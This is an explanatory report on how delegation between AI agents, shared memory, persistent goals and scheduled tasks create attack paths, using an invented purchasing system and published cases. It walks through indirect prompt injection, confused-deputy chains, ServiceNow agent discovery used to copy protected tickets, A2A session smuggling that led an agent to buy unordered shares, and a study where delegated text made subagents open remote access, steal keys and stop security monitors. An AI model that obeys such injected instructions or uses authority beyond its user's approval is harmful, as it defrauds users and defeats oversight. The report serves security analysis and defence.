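# How delegation between AI agents and changes to their memory and goals at runtime open paths for attack

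## Agents, their harnesses, and what an architecture diagram records

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act over several steps. Businesses use agents to fix code, book travel, answer customers and order goods. Many agents now hand part of their work to other agents, keep notes from one session to the next, and store goals and schedules that they can change while they run. These features move text and permissions within a system, so an attacker who can put text into one part may be able to influence another. Security teams usually look for such routes on an architecture diagram they draw at design time. How much the diagram can show depends on what happens inside an agent at each step.

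### What the harness does on each turn

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and does not run in a loop, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry the request out. That software, called the harness, builds the text the model receives, runs the tools, stores the agent's state and applies permissions.

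*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for checks and permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, manage what enters the context, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The last condition matters for security because a written request to the model to behave well does not meet it. Researchers also use "harness" for the software that grades a model on a benchmark, whereas an agent harness acts during the task.

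Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop of the company's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. In outline:

1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. It sends this text to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
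4. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the earlier text.
5. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer for the user.

One turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the accumulated conversation with each call, and when the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. This step, called compaction, can lose information. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file.

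### How a context is put together

The context is the text the model receives for one call, and the user has typed only a small part of it. In Codex, the first context of a conversation starts with a system message, the tool definitions and a set of base instructions. According to Bolin, the harness then inserts several items before the user's message: a description of the sandbox (the limits on what commands may touch) and of when to ask for permission, optional instructions from the developer, "user instructions" that the harness gathers from several sources, and a note on the current folder. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

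Claude Code similarly combines the conversation, file contents, command output, project instructions, saved memory and system instructions in its context. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file, whichever comes first. It also adds its own reminders during the work, and Anthropic tells users that these reminders may be why the model follows a rule the user never wrote.

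Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the same idea into a formula for the agent's action at step t:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is the memory that persists between sessions. The sign "~" means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. An attacker who has no access to the model can still change the action by changing what the model reads, such as a web page that enters through Tr as the result of a tool call, or a saved note that enters through M, possibly weeks after someone wrote it.

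### Why models rank system, user and tool text

All of this reaches the model as one long sequence, with markers that divide it into messages and give each message a role, such as system, user or tool. The model has to learn that a system message deserves more weight than a stranger's web page, though this is obvious to an application developer.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave higher- and lower-ranking instructions equal priority. They compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. They proposed training models on two kinds of example. When the instructions agreed, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When the instructions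 conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

The team applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. The approach became standard, but OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these numbers don't show how well current models resist attack.

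Telling a model about the ranking is a poor substitute for training. The benchmark *IHEval* (2025) tested models with an added paragraph that set out the order of priority and told them to follow it, and found no noticeable improvement.

A text's instruction level is the rank at which it is shown to the model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for model behaviour, ranks these levels from highest to lowest: root (rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

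A message's level depends on its role label, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that model training fixes the set of labels in advance. The harness attaches the label, and harnesses differ in which label they attach. Codex puts the collected "user instructions" into a user message, while the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from several components, including memory from earlier sessions. A model could rank its messages perfectly and still follow a hostile sentence if the harness had placed that sentence at a high level.

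OpenAI also allows a user to give authority to tool output, which is at the bottom level, even without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instruction file in the project folder, although the agent reads that file through a tool. The model therefore has to infer whether the user meant it to follow a particular instruction, and it can be wrong.

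### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's returns policy. In small grey type at the foot of the page, the supplier has asked any AI system that reads it to end its answer with a limerick. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the context as a tool result. If the summary ends with a limerick, an indirect prompt injection has succeeded, meaning that the agent has followed instructions hidden in outside text. Outside text is any content that an attacker may control, including web pages, emails, files in a code repository and tool results.

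The agent used its legitimate access on behalf of the supplier, who had no right to direct it. The supplier did not steal a password or exploit a bug in the harness. The case resembles an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy. In a direct injection, the person using the application types the hostile instruction. This injection is called "indirect" because the instruction arrived by another route.

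Siu and colleagues define the attack as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They object to the simpler definition, which counts any prompt inside a data input as an attack, because a filter built on it would also block legitimate work. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes a related point by placing the same email in two conversations. In one it is only information, and in the other it implies a request for project details that the system prompt forbids the agent to share.

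OpenAI's position has moved in this direction. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction found during browsing as one to ignore. Under the later *Model Spec*, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. This makes agents more useful, but it also gives attackers a reason to write instructions that look like part of the task.

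### How a security team draws a system

A static architecture diagram is a drawing, made at design time, of a system's components and the connections between them. For security work the usual form is the data-flow diagram, which has symbols for:

- external entities: people, companies or systems outside the designers' control
- processes: anything that receives data and does something with it
- data stores: files, databases and other places where data rests
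- data flows: arrows that show what moves from one box to another
- trust boundaries: lines that data or requests cross when they pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees.

This section uses an invented example, a purchasing system in a medium-sized company. Its diagram has eight boxes. Three are external entities: the purchasing manager, the suppliers' websites and the bank. Three are processes. The main agent receives the manager's requests and hands out tasks. The research agent reads supplier web pages and reports on prices and terms. The payments agent is the only one with a tool that can send money. The last two boxes are data stores: a shared memory, which holds notes about suppliers and past orders, and a daily schedule, from which the harness gives the main agent its tasks each morning. The same harness runs all three agents, but the diagram has no box for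 it.

Three trust boundaries divide the diagram. The internet boundary separates the supplier sites from the company. The payments boundary separates the payments agent from the company's other components, and the bank boundary separates the payments agent from the bank. Seventeen arrows connect the boxes.

| Arrow | From | To | What it carries | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Main agent | Requests and approvals | – |
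| 2 | Main agent | Manager | Reports and questions | – |
| 3 | Main agent | Research agent | Research tasks | – |
| 4 | Research agent | Supplier sites | Page requests | Internet |
| 5 | Supplier sites | Research agent | Web pages | Internet |
| 6 | Research agent | Main agent | Findings | – |
| 7 | Main agent | Payments agent | Payment tasks | Payments |
| 8 | Payments agent | Main agent | Confirmations | Payments |
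| 9 | Payments agent | Bank | Payment orders | Bank |
| 10 | Bank | Payments agent | Receipts | Bank |
| 11 | Research agent | Shared memory | New notes on suppliers | – |
| 12 | Shared memory | Research agent | Earlier notes | – |
| 13 | Main agent | Shared memory | Notes on orders and preferences | – |
| 14 | Shared memory | Main agent | Earlier notes | – |
| 15 | Shared memory | Payments agent | Suppliers' payment details | Payments |
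| 16 | Daily schedule | Main agent | Tasks due that day | – |
| 17 | Main agent | Daily schedule | New and changed tasks | – |

### Going through the drawing with STRIDE

Once the diagram is finished, the team asks what could go wrong at each box and arrow. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Its name comes from the initials of six types of threat.

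| Threat | Meaning | A possible entry for the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An outsider sends a request on arrow 1 as if from the manager |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a bank account number in the shared memory |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No log shows who asked for a payment |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A page request on arrow 4 contains details of a rival's offer |
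| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A supplier site returns endless pages and ties up the research agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those allowed | The research agent obtains the payment tool |

All six threats can apply to a process, but for an arrow teams usually consider only tampering, disclosure and denial of service. They look most closely at arrows that cross a trust boundary, since data there arrives from a less trusted part of the system. They record a control for each threat, such as a login, an access rule or a log, or note that they accept the risk.

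In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026), who reviews the security of such systems, describes a hypothetical office assistant. Its mailbox has authentication and a limited scope, and a filter screens the documents the assistant retrieves. Only authorised staff can reach the model and its system prompt, and the tools are on an approved list with permission checks. Each component would pass a security review on its own, but Schneider argues that an attack can still run through all of them in sequence while each works as designed.

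The purchasing system makes that argument concrete. Suppose the attacker is a supplier who controls only one web page, and the harm is a payment that the manager did not authorise. An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from the attacker to the harm. Which routes from the supplier's web page to a payment can a reviewer see in this diagram, and which form only while the system runs?

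## Delegation between agents and the transfer of authority

In the purchasing system's diagram, the main agent delegates tasks to the research agent (arrow 3) and the payments agent (arrow 7). The two arrows look alike, but only the payments agent can send money. The diagram does not show who permitted the receiving agent to act, within what limits, or on whose behalf. A reviewer needs those facts to trace how a supplier's web page could lead to a payment, because such an attack relies on permissions that the company granted for good reasons.

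### What counts as delegation

An agent delegates when it gives another agent a task and some authority to carry it out. Authority is the set of effects the surrounding system permits an agent to cause on someone's behalf, such as fetching a page, changing a file or sending money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility for the result.

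*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a form of access control with a structure borrowed from contract law. A human delegates authority to an agent, which may pass part of that authority to another agent. The delegation can be limited to one region, expire at a set time, require approval from several people, or allow only a fixed number of hand-offs. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that use a person's online accounts, adds that the person must be able to withdraw the permission, because otherwise the arrangement starts to look like a transfer of the account.

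Several other exchanges look like delegation but leave authority in different hands.

| Exchange | Example | Who holds authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The payments agent runs its payment tool | The agent that made the call |
| Plain message | The research agent reports that a supplier has raised its prices | Each agent holds what it held before |
| Delegation | The main agent asks the research agent to compare three suppliers and lets it fetch their pages | The main agent keeps its authority, and the research agent holds a share that the main agent can withdraw |
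| Full handover | A manager leaves, and a successor takes over the purchasing account | The successor alone |
| Impersonation | The research agent logs in to a supplier's site as the manager | The manager keeps the authority, and the research agent can use it under the manager's name |

The distinction between delegation and impersonation comes from *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one security token for another. A token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the person, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the person whose rights are in use and the agent using them. Either kind of token can have a narrow scope and a short life, so the difference is in what an investigator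 can find out later. If an agent impersonating a manager made a wrong payment, the bank's log would show only the manager.

Plain messages and delegated tasks both reach the receiving model as text, which makes them harder to tell apart. If the receiving agent already has a powerful tool, a sentence from another agent may be enough to make it use that tool, without any transfer of authority.

### Attenuation

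Attenuation is the rule that a delegate receives no more authority than its delegator holds, and preferably only what the task needs. Write A for an agent's authority and N for the authority that the task needs. In its stricter form the rule is:

A(delegate) ⊆ A(delegator) ∩ N(task)

"⊆" means that the set on the left is contained in the set on the right, and "∩" means the overlap of two sets. If every agent in a chain follows the rule, authority can't grow at any hand-off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states the same requirement for every edge of a graph whose nodes include users, agents, subagents and tools.

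Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an agent access to particular rows of a database or a single operation rather than a whole tool, so that a breach at the end of a delegation chain doesn't spread through the system. They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can do a job well may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it.

The payments agent doesn't fit the rule. The main agent has no payment tool, so under the formula it has no power to pay that it could pass on. The company gave the payments agent that power by installing the tool when it set the system up, and the main agent's task only prompts the payments agent to use it. The company did this to keep the tool away from agents that don't need it. As a result, the payments agent works under two permissions at once, as a compiler did in the 1970s. One is the company's standing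 permission to send money, and the other is the manager's approval of a particular order.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, and the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

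A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no satisfactory check to add to the compiler. It couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. A check for the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

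His preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each of which joins a party to a resource it may reach. The condition has three parts:

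1. (user, resource) ∉ R: the user may not reach the resource.
2. (agent, resource) ∈ R: the agent may reach it.
3. The agent reaches the resource because the user asked.

In one example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database and gives the employee the salaries.

The condition is written for a logged-in user. It can be applied to a chain of agents by replacing "user" with "requester", meaning whoever the request came from. Suppose the purchasing manager has approved a €400 order of paper, and the supplier's page contains a sentence saying that new customers must pay a €900 deposit.

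1. The research agent fetches the page (arrow 5) and includes the deposit in its findings (arrow 6).
2. The main agent treats the deposit as part of the order and sends the payments agent a task to pay €900 (arrow 7).
3. The payments agent, whose tool accepts any amount up to €5,000, sends the order to the bank (arrow 9).

All three parts hold here, because the supplier has no right to order payments from the company's account, the payments agent has that right, and it paid because the supplier asked. But if the payments agent takes the manager to be the requester, the first part fails, because the manager may order payments. Checking only whether the requester is allowed to spend money would therefore let the €900 through. The payments agent received the task from the main agent, which regularly passes on the manager's orders, and the task may not show which words came from the supplier.

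Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for requests by logged-in users, so they would probably class this case as an indirect prompt injection. Both terms can describe the same event, since "injection" refers to how the supplier's text got in and "confused deputy" to whose authority it used. Viewing the case as a confused deputy suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on spotting hostile text. If the task had carried the manager's actual approval, to pay this supplier once and no more than €400, the harness could have refused the payment.

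### A search agent and a smart lock

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a confused deputy scenario with two agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that sends each agent's messages to all the others. One agent in the household system managed the locks and had a tool for opening the front door. The user then installed a third-party web-browsing application, which came with its own search agent and search tool.

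In the version with a malicious agent, the attack ran as follows:

1. The application's developer had written a hidden instruction into the search agent's system prompt, telling it to have the door unlocked before each search. The user couldn't see this prompt.
2. The user asked for an ordinary web search.
3. The search agent broadcast a request to unlock the front door.
4. The smart-lock agent received the request and called its unlocking tool.

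The search agent never had access to the lock, but it needed only a way to message an agent that did and that treated messages from other agents as a reason to act.

In the second version, the search agent was benign. The attacker put the instruction into web content, and the agent retrieved it during a search and passed the request to the smart-lock agent. This is an indirect prompt injection followed by a confused deputy attack. Ji and colleagues report that these attacks also worked in the standard version of AutoGen and in AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly instead of broadcasting. These were proofs of concept, and the team gives no success rate, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

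The team's defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces the rules whatever the agents decide. It works in three stages:

- **Labels.** Each agent is marked as trusted or unfiltered. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, how private its output is, and whether its output can be trusted.
- **A graph.** While the system handles a request, SEAgent records every message, tool call and result as an arrow from one node to another.
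- **Rules.** Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of forbidden patterns. It can block the call, ask the user or let the call through, and it allows anything that no rule covers.

One SEAgent rule forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low, however many agents lie between them. The browsing application's search agent is unfiltered because the application came from an unverified source, and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive. When the smart-lock agent tried to open the door, SEAgent found the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the tool and blocked the call.

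The paper works through this defence only for the malicious agent. If the owner had labelled the honest search agent as trusted, that rule wouldn't apply to the injected version. SEAgent also forbids paths from unfiltered external content to tools that make changes of moderate or high sensitivity, and this second rule should catch the injected version.

SEAgent's measured results come mainly from tests of single agents. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another such benchmark, attack success rates against the unprotected agent ranged from 7.19% to 46.08% for instructions in tool results, and from 49.67% to 80.00% for instructions planted in a document database. SEAgent again reduced every rate to zero. These results depend on correct labels, which the team produced with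 a language model and then checked by hand.

SEAgent's effect on useful work was mixed. On a set of everyday tool tasks, it wrongly blocked 5.13% of tasks that needed three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. With its memory component switched on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent.

Ji and colleagues also ran travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five. SEAgent completed 74.24% of the travel goals and 63.11% of the mortgage goals, against 71.97% and 52.46% for the baseline. But they left the labels and rules out of this test because language models were simulating the tools, so the results don't measure how often the rules would block legitimate delegation.

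In the purchasing system, the rule would block every order that depends on a supplier's price, because each one follows the forbidden path from a supplier's page to a payment. The company could have SEAgent ask the manager instead of blocking the order. SEAgent would then also offer to always allow the pattern, which adds a permanent exception for that flow of information. A manager tired of being asked might accept, and the exception would later let the €900 deposit through as well, unless someone had added conditions on the amount and the payee.

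### Delegates chosen while the system runs

In the purchasing system, the designers decided which agents may receive tasks. In other systems, the software looks for a suitable delegate when it needs one, so the diagram may show the agents but not which of them will work together.

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, described an attack on one such system, ServiceNow's Now Assist. Now Assist adds AI agents to ServiceNow's software for handling support tickets and other internal requests. When one agent can't finish a task, a component called the orchestrator searches for another that can. This works only if the underlying model supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is set as discoverable. ServiceNow's defaults met all three conditions. Agents that an administrator deployed to the same chat channel joined the same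 team automatically, often without the administrator realising it.

Aaron Costello, then a researcher at AppOmni, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One sorted tickets into categories, and the other could read, create and change records. The attack went as follows:

1. A user with few rights created a ticket. This user could not read other people's tickets.
2. The ticket's description told any agent that read it to copy the contents of a protected ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it needed help.
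3. An administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket.
4. The sorting agent recruited the record agent, which read the protected ticket and copied its contents.
5. The user opened their own ticket and read the protected text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary account the administrator role and to send data out by email.

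The case meets the formal condition almost exactly. The user couldn't read the protected ticket, but the agents could, and they read it because of instructions in the user's text. The case also shows the limits of the weaker form of attenuation. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, here an administrator, so no agent had more authority than the administrator. A limit based on the task would have stopped the attack, because sorting one ticket doesn't require permission to read and copy another.

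According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was expected under certain default settings and was not a bug in the AI. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding because it announced a product that blocks such attacks on ServiceNow on 19 November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025). Costello's account also gives no success rate. ServiceNow's reported confirmation still supports the central claim about how discovery works. Costello advises administrators to put agents with different duties in separate teams and to require a person's approval for powerful tools.

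On 31 October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack in the opposite direction. In its tests, the delegate attacked the agent that had given it a task. The agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. A2A lets two agents hold a conversation over many turns, with each keeping a record of the earlier turns.

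Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, using two agents it built: a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant that ran as a remote service. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant sent its own messages in the same session. In one test, it asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it sent extra "processing requirements", and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as expected. A developer's view showed the exchanges, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the summary.

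The financial assistant had delegated a news search without giving its delegate any authority to trade. But it treated the delegate's messages as requests to act on, so it became a deputy for its own delegate. Attenuation did not prevent this because it limits only the authority passed to a delegate, not the messages the delegate sends back.

Unit 42 does not claim that A2A itself is flawed, and it had not seen the attack in real use. It reports no reply from Google, which developed the protocol. It recommends confirming sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence and comparing each incoming message with the user's original request. It also recommends signing agent cards, in which A2A agents describe what they can do. A signature can prove who issued a card, but it doesn't protect against a trusted agent that an attacker has taken over.

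An attacker can use the card itself to attack an agent that is still choosing a delegate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes research in which the host agent's model followed instructions in a hostile card because the harness had put the card's text directly into the context. The attack could send user data to an address that the attacker controlled.

The two cases differ in who can fix them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how far the interacting agents share common rules, and finds that an organisation can apply fewer controls as its agents deal with outsiders. A ServiceNow customer can regroup its own agents in an afternoon, but a firm that uses a remote research assistant can control only its own side of the conversation. Unit 42 therefore considers the risk of session smuggling lower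 where one administrator runs every agent. The ServiceNow attacker still reached agents under a single administrator by using a support ticket.

### When someone withdraws permission mid-task

Delegation differs from a handover partly because the delegator can take the authority back. Revoking it is simple when one service checks one permission, but harder when the first delegate has already used its permission to obtain a further permission for another agent.

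Suppose that at nine o'clock the purchasing manager gives the main agent a token that lets it place orders until noon. The main agent exchanges it for a narrower token, with which the payments agent can pay one supplier until noon. At 9:20 the manager hears that the supplier is in financial trouble and withdraws the permission. The main agent's token stops working, but the payments agent's token may remain valid until noon. Under *RFC 8693*, an exchange happens once and creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. *RFC 8693* states that passing on a withdrawal may be desirable, but leaves this to whoever builds the system.

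A permission that expires limits the damage without the delegate having to receive any message. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. A shorter period leaves less time for misuse but can stop a long job halfway. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a faster response, in which the system cancels active tokens along the whole chain if monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. They have not tested whether the signal would reach every delegate in time.

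Withdrawing permission affects only later checks, even if the withdrawal reaches every token. If the harness checked the payments agent's permission only when the task began, not before each tool call, a payment at 9:30 would still go through. A payment made at 9:10 has already left the account. Tomašev and colleagues therefore would let software reassign a failed task if its effects can be undone, but they say a failure in a critical task with permanent effects should stop the work or go to a person.

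Withdrawing permission also leaves the task in the delegate's context. The payments agent may try again, receive an error and look for another way to finish. In a system with agent discovery, it could recruit a second agent that still has permission to pay. The manager would then have to withdraw permission for the task from all agents, not only from the one that first received it.

A delegate can also keep running after its supervisor stops. Suppose the main agent starts the research agent on a six-hour survey of suppliers, and the main agent's session then crashes. If the harness runs the two loops separately, the research agent continues as an orphaned delegate. It still has its permissions and keeps adding notes to the shared memory, but the main agent, which had the reason for the survey in its context and could have cancelled it, is no longer running.

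Orphans, agents that keep running after their delegator stops, are harder to notice when each agent monitors only the one it delegated to. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may be unable to watch C directly, because the two have no agreement or use different monitoring systems. They propose that B monitor C and send A signed reports. But if B stops, the reports stop too, and A can't tell from their absence whether C has finished, failed or kept going.

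Stopping every delegate along with its supervisor would interrupt some work that is supposed to continue after the user has gone home. Jones and colleagues allow such work to continue with a refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new access after the original credential expires. But the token would also let an orphaned delegate keep its access after its supervisor has stopped. One compromise is a permission that expires unless a running supervisor renews it every few minutes, with a named person as the fallback for overnight jobs.

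### A delegate that only returns text

The definition of delegation requires a transfer of authority, so it's unclear whether using an agent with no tools counts. If the company replaced its research agent with one that can't browse, write notes or contact other agents, the harness would give the new agent the text of a supplier's page, the agent would return a summary, and the main agent would decide what to do. Because the new agent can't cause any effects itself, on a strict reading the main agent would be requesting information from it rather than delegating to it.

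Yet the summary can determine what the company buys. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that a user has told to order ingredients. The recipe page names a particular payment card, and the assistant uses that card. Paying for the ingredients serves the user's task, so a check for that alone would not detect a problem. But the assistant followed the website's text in choosing the card, a choice only the user should make.

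Ji and colleagues produced a similar result against CaMeL, a defence that divides the work between two models. One plans the tool calls from the owner's request alone, and the other reads outside text but cannot change the plan. A homeowner asked the system to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that made the system mistake the attacker's ID for the daughter's, so it followed the plan and gave the attacker access.

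It is more useful to keep the definition of a delegate than to widen it to anything that influences an agent, because every web page would then count and the word would no longer help anyone decide which permissions to limit. For each value an agent returns, one can instead ask whether the surrounding system would have stopped a different answer. If the main agent's harness compares the summary with limits that the manager has set, the main agent still holds the authority. If the returned value goes straight into a tool call with no check that could reject it, the system has let the text-only agent decide that part of the action. In the CaMeL case, the reading model determined who could open the door even though it had no tool for the door.

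The same question applies to the supplier's deposit. If the manager's approval fixes the payee and caps the amount at €400, the research agent's findings can change little except the amount below that cap. Without those limits, the research agent in effect sets the amount, and so does anyone who can edit the page it reads. Their influence passes through arrow 6, which crosses no trust boundary on the diagram.

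## How the origin of an instruction is lost when it is passed on

The task reaches the payments agent as a request from the main agent, with nothing to show that the €900 deposit came from a supplier's web page. The system has lost the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it passed through. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss in six widely used coding agents. Hostile text usually failed when an agent read it in a file, but it succeeded far more often once the harness had passed it to a model as a user's message.

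### Origin level and presented level

He and colleagues compare two instruction levels for the same piece of text, c. The origin level, P(c), is the level at which the text first enters the agent. The presented level, Pₕ(c), is the level the harness gives the text when it builds a later context. The levels have this order:

tool < user < system

"System" here covers everything the harness places above ordinary user messages, including developer instructions and the configuration of a custom subagent. An instruction privilege escalation occurs when the presented level is above the origin level:

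Pₕ(c) > P(c)

The origin level of a text depends on how it arrived, not on the name of the file. Codex automatically loads the project file AGENTS.md at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load a file of the same name at the system level. When an agent opens an ordinary file with a reading or search tool, the text enters at the tool level.

The condition can be met without any harm, as when a main agent finds a correct installation step in a file and delegates it, which raises the step from tool level to user level. An attack also requires hostile text and a model that acts on it. Whether the condition is met is clearer for copied text than for rewritten text, because He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output.

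### From a repository file to a subagent

In one of the study's cases, the attacker controls a code repository and wants the agent to start a server that lets outsiders run commands on the user's computer. A sentence asking for this takes the following route:

1. The main agent opens a file in the repository, and the harness returns the sentence as a tool result. Its origin level is tool.
2. The file also encourages the agent to delegate the work, so the main agent puts the request into a task for a subagent.
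3. The harness creates a new context for the subagent and inserts the task as a user message. The presented level is now user.
4. The subagent treats the request as coming from its user and starts the server.

Every component worked as designed, including the subagent, which followed the ranking its developers had trained it to follow. In older attacks, the attacker had to make the model mistake a tool result for a user message, for example by imitating the markers that separate messages, but here the harness itself applied a real user label.

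He and colleagues compared this route with a direct request, using GPT-5.5 in Codex both times. When the file asked the main agent to start the server itself, the agent read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. The subagent started the server, but besides receiving the instruction under a different label, it began with a fresh context and did not inspect the code first. To isolate the label's effect, a test would give two subagents the same task and history and change only the message's role. The study reports no such test, so it shows that delegation gets past the refusal but not how much of the effect comes from the label.

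### Goals, schedules and installed subagents

Other features of a harness raise text in the same way, and some of them need no second agent.

| Route | What the agent does with the text | Where the harness puts it later | Change of level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Writes it into a task | A user message to the subagent | Tool to user |
| Persistent goal | Stores it as an objective | A user message on later turns | Tool to user |
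| Scheduled task | Stores it with a time | A user message at that time | Tool to user |
| Installed subagent | Runs a script that saves it as configuration | The subagent's system prompt | Tool to system |

A persistent goal is a stored objective that the harness gives the agent every turn until it is met or dropped. A scheduled task can put days between the hostile file and the harmful action, which makes the cause harder to trace. An installed subagent remains after the harness restarts and can affect work on requests unrelated to the original file.

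Qwen Code handles goals differently. Its harness only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call. The text should therefore come back as a tool result and keep its low level. Only the user can set a goal in Qwen Code. He et al. did not test whether this design resists attack.

### What the experiments measured

The team paired each harness with one model and set 13 attack objectives, such as stealing a service's secret key, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and opening remote access to the machine. The agent encountered the hostile text while setting up and launching a small to-do-list application. The attack code was undisguised Python, so the model could have read it and seen what it did. Each case allowed up to ten attempts.

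For comparison, the team tried three known attacks that leave the text at the tool level. One presented the harmful script as a required security check, one imitated the model's own reasoning, and one imitated the format of a user message. They succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of method, harness and objective, 14 of them on Gemini CLI. The table gives the results when the agent could run tools without further review.

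| Harness | Model | Objectives reached by the best tool-level attack | Objectives reached by delegation | Delegation's success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
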